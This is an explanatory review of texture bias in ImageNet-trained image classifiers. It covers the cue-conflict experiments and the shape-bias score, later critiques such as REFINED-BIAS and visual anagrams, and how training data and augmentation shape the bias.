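# Texture Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks as a Case of Shortcut Learning

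## The cue-conflict experiment and the shape-bias score

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to label an object by its surface pattern rather than its shape when the two point to different classes. The standard illustration comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, in which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. To a person, the result still looks like a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining probability of about 0.1%. For the original photograph, the network's top choice was "tabby cat", at 71.1%.

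ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). It passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which applies the same small learned filters at every position. Each filter produces a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in the first layers cover a few pixels and respond to features such as edges. Filters in later layers take their input from earlier layers, so each one covers a larger part of the image. The network then outputs a probability for every class. It is usually trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

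Researchers normally test such a network on ImageNet photographs held back from training. In those photographs a cat's outline nearly always appears with cat fur, so a high score doesn't show which of the two the network uses. To find out, researchers need test images that differ systematically from the training data, called out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares this method with neuroscience experiments in which researchers discovered what cells in the visual system respond to by showing animals unnatural bar-like patterns.

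### Two accounts of object recognition

In 2018 most researchers assumed that CNNs recognise objects by building up their shapes: early layers find edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and late layers combine parts into a car. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had provided decent evidence for this in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named 80–90% of the coloured drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% without colour and by a further 30% when the drawings were reduced to black silhouettes, but it was still far above chance. The networks also grouped unfamiliar shapes much as people did. Kubilius and his co-authors concluded that CNNs learn abstract representations of shape.

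The rival account was that CNNs recognise textures, and that the arrangement of the whole object matters much less. The best evidence for it came from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015), which reduced the filter responses of a CNN called VGG-19 to a summary that discards where in the image each response occurred. A linear classifier trained on that summary alone had the right class among its five best guesses 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the full network. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge later found that CNNs still recognise pictures with a scrambled layout, and Bethge and Wieland Brendel found that networks restricted to small patches do surprisingly well on ImageNet. Pedro Ballester and Ricardo de Araújo had also found that CNNs do badly on sketches. These results make it plausible that texture is enough for ImageNet, but they don't establish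 whether an ordinary CNN, which is free to use either shape or texture, relies on texture.

Geirhos's group came to the question through work on noisy images. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, they had trained a network on pictures degraded by one kind of noise until it outperformed people on them. The network then failed completely on another kind of noise that looked almost the same to people. The group asked which property of a picture even a little noise would spoil. Fine local structure fits that description, since outlines survive a good deal of noise.

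### Why silhouettes and edge drawings could not decide it

Geirhos and colleagues first tested how well people and networks recognise objects when texture is removed. They converted 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds into greyscale pictures, solid black silhouettes and edge drawings. Both people and networks recognised nearly all the originals and the greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes. In a later analysis of these data, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reported an average accuracy of 0.75 for people and 0.54 for sixteen CNNs. The gap was even wider on edge drawings.

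That result doesn't establish the texture account, because a silhouette differs from a photograph in more than its lack of texture. It also has no shading or colour, only two flat regions, and nothing like it appears in a network's training photographs. This kind of change in image statistics is called a domain shift, and CNNs generally perform poorly under domain shifts. A network could therefore rely on shape in photographs and still fail on silhouettes. Kubilius and colleagues found similar results, with networks well above chance but below people, and interpreted them as evidence *for* shape.

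Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, describe a related difficulty they call the "latency problem", in which a network may contain information about shape that other cues overshadow. Poor performance without texture therefore does not prove that the network lacks shape information.

Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping both cues in the image and making them conflict. The image then has colour, shading and detail throughout, so it is closer to the training images, and the network's answer shows which cue determined its classification. The conflict images are only relatively close to the training data, however, and two years later Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann listed them among their out-of-distribution stimuli, along with the silhouettes and edge drawings.

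### How to give a cat an elephant's skin

The pictures come from style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge developed in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) to render photographs in the style of famous paintings. It needs one image for content (here the cat) and one for style (here the elephant skin), and measures both with the layers of VGG-19.

The procedure first passes the cat through VGG-19 and stores the filter responses in one fairly high layer. Responses at that height pin down what objects are in the picture and how they are arranged, and leave the exact pixels loose. Next it passes the elephant skin through the same network and computes, in several layers from low to high, a table called the Gram matrix. Write $F^l_{ik}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. The entry for filters $i$ and $j$ is

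$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}.$$

An entry is large when the two filters respond strongly in the same places. It doesn't depend on where those places are, because the formula adds up over all positions $k$. Suppose one filter responds 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions and another responds 1, 0, 0, 1. Multiplying position by position and adding gives 1. Shuffling the positions the same way for both filters only reorders the products, so the sum is still 1. The Gram matrix therefore records, for example, that wrinkles occur together with grey, but not where on the animal they occur.

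The summary keeps some spatial information, because a filter in a high layer covers a sizeable patch of the image and the summary retains whatever arrangement the filter responds to inside that patch. When Gatys and colleagues generated new images from the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph, the results preserved local structure but jumbled the overall layout. The preserved regions grew as the researchers included higher layers.

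The last step starts from an image of random noise. The algorithm measures how far this image's responses are from the cat's, and how far its Gram matrices are from the elephant skin's, and combines the two mismatches into one number:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}.$$

It then works out how each pixel should change to lower that number, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats until the noise has become a cat shape with elephant skin. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between content and style. Gatys and colleagues point out that content and style cannot be completely separated, and that usually no image matches both perfectly. Every conflict image is therefore a compromise, and in some of them one cue is much clearer than the other.

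### What counts as shape and what counts as texture

Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" to mean a property of the pictured object, such as its shape, texture or colour. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. These include contours inside the silhouette (the outer boundary), such as the line where a cat's foreleg crosses its chest.

The experimenters define a texture as an image, or a region of one, "with spatially stationary statistics", meaning that the statistics are the same everywhere in the region, as with fur or elephant skin. For animals, this fits the everyday sense of the word. Bottles and bicycles have no comparable covering, so for man-made things the experimenters used pictures of many such objects crowded together. A wall of bottles, for example, is a "bottle texture" because its statistics are much the same all over.

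The definition is consistent, but it may count some shape recognition as texture recognition. A bottle texture is full of small bottle outlines, so a network that answers "bottle" to an airplane made of bottles may be recognising the shape of a bottle. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist whose 2015 review Geirhos and colleagues quote as a statement of the shape account, told Quanta Magazine, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." For at least some of the images, then, the conflict is between the overall shape of one large object and the smaller shapes that fill it.

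### The experiment

The stimuli cover 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). The shapes come from 160 object photographs, ten per category, and the textures from another 48 pictures, three per category. The experimenters tested four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced any source picture that one of the four misclassified. Without this check, a network that did not answer "elephant" might simply have failed to recognise the elephant-skin texture in the original picture.

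The two sets allow 7,680 pairings, too many for one sitting, so the experimenters made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these images, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with bicycle texture. The analysis excludes these because their cues don't conflict, leaving 1,200 images.

Ten people saw all 1,280 images in a laboratory, in a 47-minute session. Each trial showed a square to fix the gaze, then the image, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise cuts short the brain's further processing of the image, which makes the comparison with a single pass through a network fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were given neutral instructions to choose the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and were told that "there is no right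 or wrong answer". The paper's main text gives the image duration as 300 milliseconds, while the appendix gives 200. The shorter figure is almost certainly right, since the total trial length in the appendix adds up only with 200, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann repeat that figure.

This was one of nine experiments, which together included 97 observers and 48,560 trials. The networks were tested on the same images. The networks' outputs covered ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the experimenters mapped those classes onto the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example.

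### The shape-bias score

An answer on a conflict image can match the shape, match the texture or match neither. The shape-bias score ignores the last kind and takes the share of shape answers among the rest:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

A model counts as shape-biased if it scores above 50% and texture-biased if it scores below. Someone who clicked at random would score about 50%, since a random click is as likely to hit the shape category as the texture category.

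*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports the shape and texture rates separately. Its ResNet-50 gave the shape category on 11.7% of the images and the texture category on 48.4%, so its shape-bias score is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. On 1,200 images, that is roughly 140 shape answers and 580 texture answers. The other 480 answers, about 40% of the set, match neither cue and do not count toward the score.

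The scores in the original experiment were as follows.

| | Shape bias | Texture share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50's 22.1% is slightly above the 19.5% reported by Hermann and colleagues, but a small difference is expected because they trained their own copy of the network. The gap between people and networks is much larger than this difference. The networks also vary considerably, and AlexNet, the oldest of the four, is not far from an even split between shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues found the same bias toward texture in a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one, and in a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

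VGG-16, the most texture-biased of the four networks, is a close relative of VGG-19, whose features Gatys and colleagues' style-transfer method matches. This may or may not matter. Hermann and colleagues note the more general problem that style transfer relies on features from an ImageNet-trained CNN, so the test images are not independent of the kind of model under test.

The score became widely used. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark the de facto standard but argue that its estimates are unstable.

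### Two controls

To test whether the human result depended on how people understood the task, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same 1,280 images to two new groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape, and its answers almost exactly matched those of the neutral group. They told the other group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. This group still gave mostly shape answers and took longer, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds against 828. The experimenters inferred that people use shape by default and find it extremely hard to stop.

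The first half of that inference looks safe, but the second half looks less so. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the texture group named the correct texture on only 14.2% of trials, where chance was 6.25%. People had recognised almost all the texture pictures when shown them on their own. Either the shapes interfered, or style transfer had made many of the textures hard for humans to identify, and this control cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

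The other control did not use style transfer. The experimenters filled the black silhouettes with texture pictures, rotated to various angles, on a plain white background. Thirty-two people again favoured shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly, but they take the results as broadly consistent with the main experiment. The silhouettes also confine the texture to the object, whereas style transfer spreads it over the background too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later based an objection on this difference in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

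Baker and colleagues had meanwhile independently run a similar test on VGG-19, using 40 silhouettes filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. The network's first choice was the shape's class for 5 images, the texture's class for 4, and neither for the other 31. Of the two candidate classes, the network gave the texture's class the higher probability on 23 images and the shape's class on 17, a small difference for a sample of 40. The result depended heavily on the kind of object, with the shape's class ahead for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

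## Whether the score shows dependence on texture

The shape-bias score measures a network's preference, meaning which cue it follows when shape and texture point to different classes. It does not measure reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses when an experimenter removes a cue. A toy classifier shows how the two can differ.

Suppose a classifier gives each class points for every cue that fits it and picks the class with the most points. A cat's outline is worth 4 points to "cat" and cat fur is worth 5, and no other class ever gets more than 3 points by accident. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 5 to 4. If the other categories work the same way, the texture class wins every conflict, and the shape bias is 0%. But with the fur removed from an ordinary cat photograph, "cat" still wins with 4 points against at most 3, so although the classifier prefers texture,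 it doesn't rely on it and loses no accuracy without it.

In the next example, the outline is worth 5 points and the fur 4, and some unrelated class usually reaches 6. With both cues, "cat" gets 9 points and wins, but without the fur it usually loses 5 to 6, so this classifier relies heavily on texture. On most conflict images the unrelated class wins. The score leaves those answers out, and all the remaining answers match the shape rather than the texture, so the shape bias is 100%.

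ResNet-50's score of 22% doesn't establish how much the network depends on texture. Geirhos and colleagues treated the score as a measure of dependence when they wrote that people and networks must classify conflict images "based on the features (shape or texture) that they most rely on". Burgert and colleagues object that a network may follow a cue in a conflict image merely because that cue is more conspicuous.

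### What the conflict images contain besides texture

The score also may not measure preference well, because style transfer carries over more than a surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues point out that in one of the original images, a boat with the texture of chairs, the "texture" includes the chairs' colours and parts of their contours. A network that answers "chair" could be using any of these.

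Kim and colleagues tested for this leakage statistically. For each class, they compared how well ImageNet networks do on the conflict images with how well they do on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain no texture. If the stylised textures carried no shape information, success at recognising them should be unrelated to success on the drawings, but the two were correlated. Success at recognising the stylised shapes was correlated with success on edge drawings but hardly at all with success on silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images may be mostly local contour.

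The texture also fills the background, which gives the texture class an advantage because a CNN pools evidence from all positions. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured this effect on 86 networks, using a version of the images that confines the texture to the object. Shape scores rose substantially and consistently. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the rise from retraining on stylised images, although the networks had not changed. A plain background probably also makes the outline easier to pick out, so the rise may reflect a stronger shape cue as well as a weaker texture cue. In both cases, the score depends on how much of each cue the experimenter includes. The original control with filled silhouettes, where the texture bias shrank, is consistent with this.

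The human results may also be skewed toward shape. Participants answered by clicking on icons that resemble silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that unsure participants matched the outline in the picture to the outline on the icon. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their own participants chose among written names instead of icons, but saw no conflict images.

Kim and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. People can hardly prefer a texture they can't make out, so the human score of 95.9% probably overstates how strongly people favour shape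 over an equally clear texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the nine patches.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6×6 grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, each patch is then about 37 pixels across.
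- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This flattens fur and leaves strong edges standing.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise mask. No one saw more than one version of the same photograph. People could press an extra button to answer "not clear". The networks received the same images. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

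| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer and with more data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with captions. The version here is a vision transformer, a design that can directly combine information from distant patches of an image. CLIP's figures are very close to the human ones.

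Smoothing the texture reduced the standard ResNet-50's performance about as much as shuffling nine large patches, and far less than shuffling 36 small ones. The percentages depend on a scoring rule that counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the three figures became 88%, 36% and 84%, in the same order as before. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

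They also tested a ResNet-50 with two cues removed at once. They had trained it on ImageNet and then adapted it to several other photograph collections. The network did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained.

### How well the local-shape conclusion holds up

The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable because the alterations removed different proportions of texture and shape. Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations with two measures of fine detail and two of edge structure. By these measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 therefore lost a fifth of its accuracy with about half the texture gone, and nearly three-quarters with about four-fifths of the shape gone. These data don't show how much accuracy it would lose with four-fifths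 of the texture gone. The imbalance is hard to avoid because stronger smoothing also destroys edges, and the researchers acknowledge that they could only reduce each cue, not eliminate it.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges where the patches meet. In a control experiment, the researchers drew these edges onto unshuffled images. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on images with the grid lines alone and 0.07 on shuffled images. With a 4×4 grid, the scores were 0.81 and 0.55. The lines alone therefore account for roughly two-fifths to one-half of the drop in score. Some of that drop reflects real disruption of shape, since the lines interrupt contours, but the 28% figure almost certainly exaggerates how much ResNet-50 depends on intact local shape.

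The choice of photographs also affects the result, because most of the 800 were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain plenty of evidence for their class, so the network can lose some of it and still classify them correctly, as the first toy classifier could. Across all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 80% on the selected images, though part of the drop may be because telling apart 1,000 classes is harder than telling apart 16. Shuffling still did more harm than smoothing overall and in 88% of the classes, and accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle was 24%. The classes that suffered unusually little from shuffling included some with distinctive textures, such as zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web.

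People kept 97% of their accuracy when the nine large patches were out of order, probably because a patch 75 pixels wide often contains a whole head or wheel, which is enough to name an animal or a vehicle. This small loss doesn't show that people barely rely on global shape, since they give shape answers to conflict images almost every time. They can prefer the overall shape when cues conflict and still manage without it on an easy photograph. Networks can likewise prefer texture and still manage without it, so a small loss after smoothing can't show that a network makes little use of texture when texture is there.

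Burgert and colleagues define texture differently from Geirhos and colleagues. Burgert and colleagues count "fine-grained surface details" and repetitive patterns as texture, and the contours of parts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a wall of bottles as a texture, including the local shapes in it. Smoothing an image of such a wall leaves the outlines of the bottles in place. A network that recognised the wall by those outlines would count as relying on texture under Geirhos and colleagues' older definition, and on local shape under Burgert and colleagues' newer one.

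The disagreement is partly empirical. Fur looks much the same after shuffling, so a network that used only fine surface pattern should have done fairly well on the 6×6 shuffle. The standard ResNet-50 did not, even after a generous allowance for the grid lines, so it evidently needs structures larger than the grain of a surface. The two groups agree that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 gets most of its evidence from small regions and depends on them much more than people do. They also agree that the architecture doesn't fix this. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves made ResNet-50 favour shape by changing its training images, so a claim that CNNs are not *inherently* biased towards texture contradicts a stronger thesis than theirs.

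### Testing shape and texture on separate images

The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network can recognise overall. Kim and colleagues describe one network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and another that identifies 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the first recognises very little. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes.

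Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape recognition and texture recognition on separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral, with 300 images per class. For a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior, and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them.

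They then look at where the correct class comes in the network's full ranking of classes. If the correct class for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the network's sensitivity to the cue is the average reciprocal rank over the $N$ images:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, so a near miss gets partial credit. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

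The new images are much clearer to people. Agreement between observers rose from 0.29 to 0.80 for textures and from 0.73 to 0.98 for shapes. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones, which is no preference at all. (Its listed sensitivities, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, actually give 0.50, but the difference is trivial.)

Measuring shape and texture sensitivity separately also reveals differences that don't show up in the ratio. A network can have a higher shape bias than another and still be less sensitive to shape. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with small, deliberately misleading alterations. Its shape bias on the old conflict images was 74%, against 22% for the ordinary network. On the new images, it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57).

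The scores of 0.77 and 0.49 measure different things, because no image in REFINED-BIAS contains a conflict between shape and texture. The new score compares how well a network recognises classes such as hourglasses from contours with how well it recognises classes such as strawberries from surface patches, and it depends on which classes are in each group. When the researchers included less distinctive classes, most of the differences they expected between training methods were no longer statistically significant. The use of white contours on black also brings back the domain shift that made the original edge drawings hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs still get the exact class right for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. This is good evidence that the networks can recognise the images, but it doesn't show which cue a network would follow if both were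 present and equally clear.

Doshi and colleagues also wanted an absolute measure, and they focused on the arrangement of the whole object. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a network that relies only on what is inside each patch gives the same answer twice. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories, and guessing would succeed on about 1% of them.

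ResNet-50 succeeded on 17%. A SigLIP model, trained on images paired with text, succeeded on 78%, close to the human level. Networks limited to regions up to 33 pixels wide stayed below 6%, so the joins between patches don't reveal the answer. Inside ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal, right up to the last layer. Training on stylised images, which greatly raises the shape-bias score, barely changed the score on this test.

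These results undermine the shape-bias score as a measure of shape recognition, but they support much of what Geirhos and colleagues used it to argue, since an ordinary ResNet-50 is poor at using the arrangement of an object's parts. Some of its difficulty may come from the style of the pictures, which look like black paintings on grey rather than ImageNet photographs.

### Texture and errors on natural photographs

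All these tests use altered or generated images. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for the influence of texture in unaltered photographs and firmly concluded that the networks are biased toward texture.

The researchers began by showing ResNet-50 about 360,000 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid", "fluffy" and "waffled". They used its outputs to build a profile of each texture, showing which object classes the network associates with it. The network tended to classify grids as window screens, for example. They then assigned each photograph a texture by comparing the network's output for it with the 56 profiles and choosing the closest. They called the most common texture in each class its dominant texture.

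Hoak and colleagues found that the networks they tested were far more accurate on ImageNet photographs that had the dominant texture of their class than on those that had another texture, with a difference of up to 66%. They also examined ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that ImageNet networks misclassify with high confidence. Over 90% of these had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class, and in up to 60% the texture was the dominant one for the class the network wrongly chose. The researchers conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

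However, the method derives its texture labels from the network's own output. If ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of a lizard as a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for whichever texture it associates with honeycombs, and the method will label the photograph with that texture whether or not the texture is there. The label is then almost certain to mismatch the true class and match the wrong one. The 90% figure is also less striking than it sounds, because a texture picked at random from 56 would miss the dominant one about 98% of the time.

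The researchers checked the labels against human judgement. Ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs and agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". So the labels reflect something visible, and the photographs that ResNet-50 mistakes for honeycombs do have similar-looking surfaces. But the check didn't cover the misclassified photographs, where the circularity matters most. A fairer test would have people label the textures in those photographs without knowing the network's predictions.

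## Where the texture preference comes from

A network's preference for texture could come from its training images or from its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If fur identifies cats in ImageNet more reliably than outlines do, the data explain the preference, because any good learner will come to favour fur. But if both cues work equally well, a consistent preference for fur has to come from the learner. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the data were responsible. Their evidence is good, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion.

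### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that no filter, even in the last layer, covers more than a small square of the image. The network adds up the evidence from all the squares, regardless of their arrangement. With squares 9 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, the correct class is among a BagNet's top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

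A square 9 pixels wide is too small to contain a cat's outline, so ImageNet clearly permits a local solution. But such a square can contain a bit of contour as well as fur, so the result is better evidence about small regions than about texture in particular.

### Taking the local solution away

Geirhos and colleagues then built a dataset in which small patches would be little help in classifying images. Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) contains every ImageNet photograph, repainted once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Photographs of cats get the same range of styles as photographs of cars, so the brushwork carries no information about the class. The large outlines mostly survive.

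The slow style-transfer method behind the conflict images would have taken far too long for 1.3 million photographs. The researchers used a faster one, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which needs only a single pass. A CNN computes feature maps for the photograph and the painting. AdaIN then shifts and rescales each of the photograph's maps, $x$, until its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ match those of the painting's map, $y$:

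$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. Rescaling a whole map changes how strongly a filter responds but not where it responds most, so the picture keeps its layout. Using different methods for the training and test images made it less likely that a network would score well by learning the quirks of a single method.

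The table gives top-five accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

| | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Every network is less accurate on SIN than on ImageNet, but ResNet-50 keeps 85% of its ImageNet accuracy, while the smallest BagNet keeps only 14%. Stylising therefore removes most of the useful information in tiny patches but leaves enough larger structure to identify the object.

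Training on SIN raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet because this gave better results, so they showed that a network can lose a texture preference, not that it can avoid acquiring one. A bigger gap in the argument is that texture is useless in SIN, so a network that classifies its training images correctly must be using something else, whatever its inductive bias. The 81% therefore shows that the architecture can favour shape, but not which cue it would favour if both worked.

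The network trained on Open Images was texture-biased too, so the preference isn't unique to ImageNet. If it comes from the data, the cause is probably something that large photograph collections have in common, or something in how researchers train on them.

### Crops, colour, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of little S's. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture. Both come from the same alphabet, so naming the large letter and naming the small one are equally solvable tasks in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. The researchers inferred that texture bias comes from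 training on ImageNet and not from the inductive biases of CNNs.

Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it. A crop covering a tenth of a cat photograph may well contain fur, but it can hardly contain the whole cat. Random cropping therefore makes the outline a less reliable guide to the class, while affecting texture much less. ResNet-50's shape bias was 28.4% when trained with a fixed central crop and 19.5% with random crops. Random cropping also lowered shape bias in the other three architectures. Cropping clearly contributes to the texture preference, but even the centre-cropped networks were texture-biased.

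The researchers then changed how the training images looked. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the two middle columns give the shares of all conflict images that the network classified by shape and by texture.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
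| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network's shape answers more than tripled, so it didn't merely get worse at textures. The first two changes didn't reduce accuracy. The later ones lowered it by about five and a half points, probably because fine local detail helps to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs.

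The best evidence for the data account is that fairly natural changes to how the photographs looked turned a texture-biased network into a shape-biased one, even though the architecture and the underlying photographs stayed the same.

### Labels and architecture

ImageNet's labels might also push networks toward texture, because the classes include many dog breeds with similar shapes and different coats. Hermann and colleagues tested this with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by training a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. They then trained only a final classifier on the ImageNet labels. The resulting shape bias was 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But SimCLR's alterations include colour distortion and blur, and a supervised network trained with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations seem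 to explain the gain, rather than the missing labels.

Another label-free task, predicting how far a photograph has been rotated, gave 32.3% for ResNet-50 and 47.0% for AlexNet. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help with this task.

Changing the architecture had less effect. Attention combines information from different positions using weights that depend on the content at those positions, whereas convolution uses fixed weights. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. This attention covered only a small neighbourhood, so the experiment does not show what happens when a network can compare distant parts of an image directly. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%.

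Texture-biased networks also contain shape information. Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of conflict images from the responses of inner layers. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers recovered the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Chance was 6.25% in each case. Shape became harder to recover in later layers. So part of the preference arises late, when a network uses the information it has extracted to classify the image.

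### When both cues predict the label

The Navon experiment has the same limitation as the SIN experiment. Only one cue predicted the labels each network was trained on, so the results show what CNNs can learn when they have no alternative. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually indicate the same class. A better test would be to train a network on images where either cue predicts the class, then measure which one it learned.

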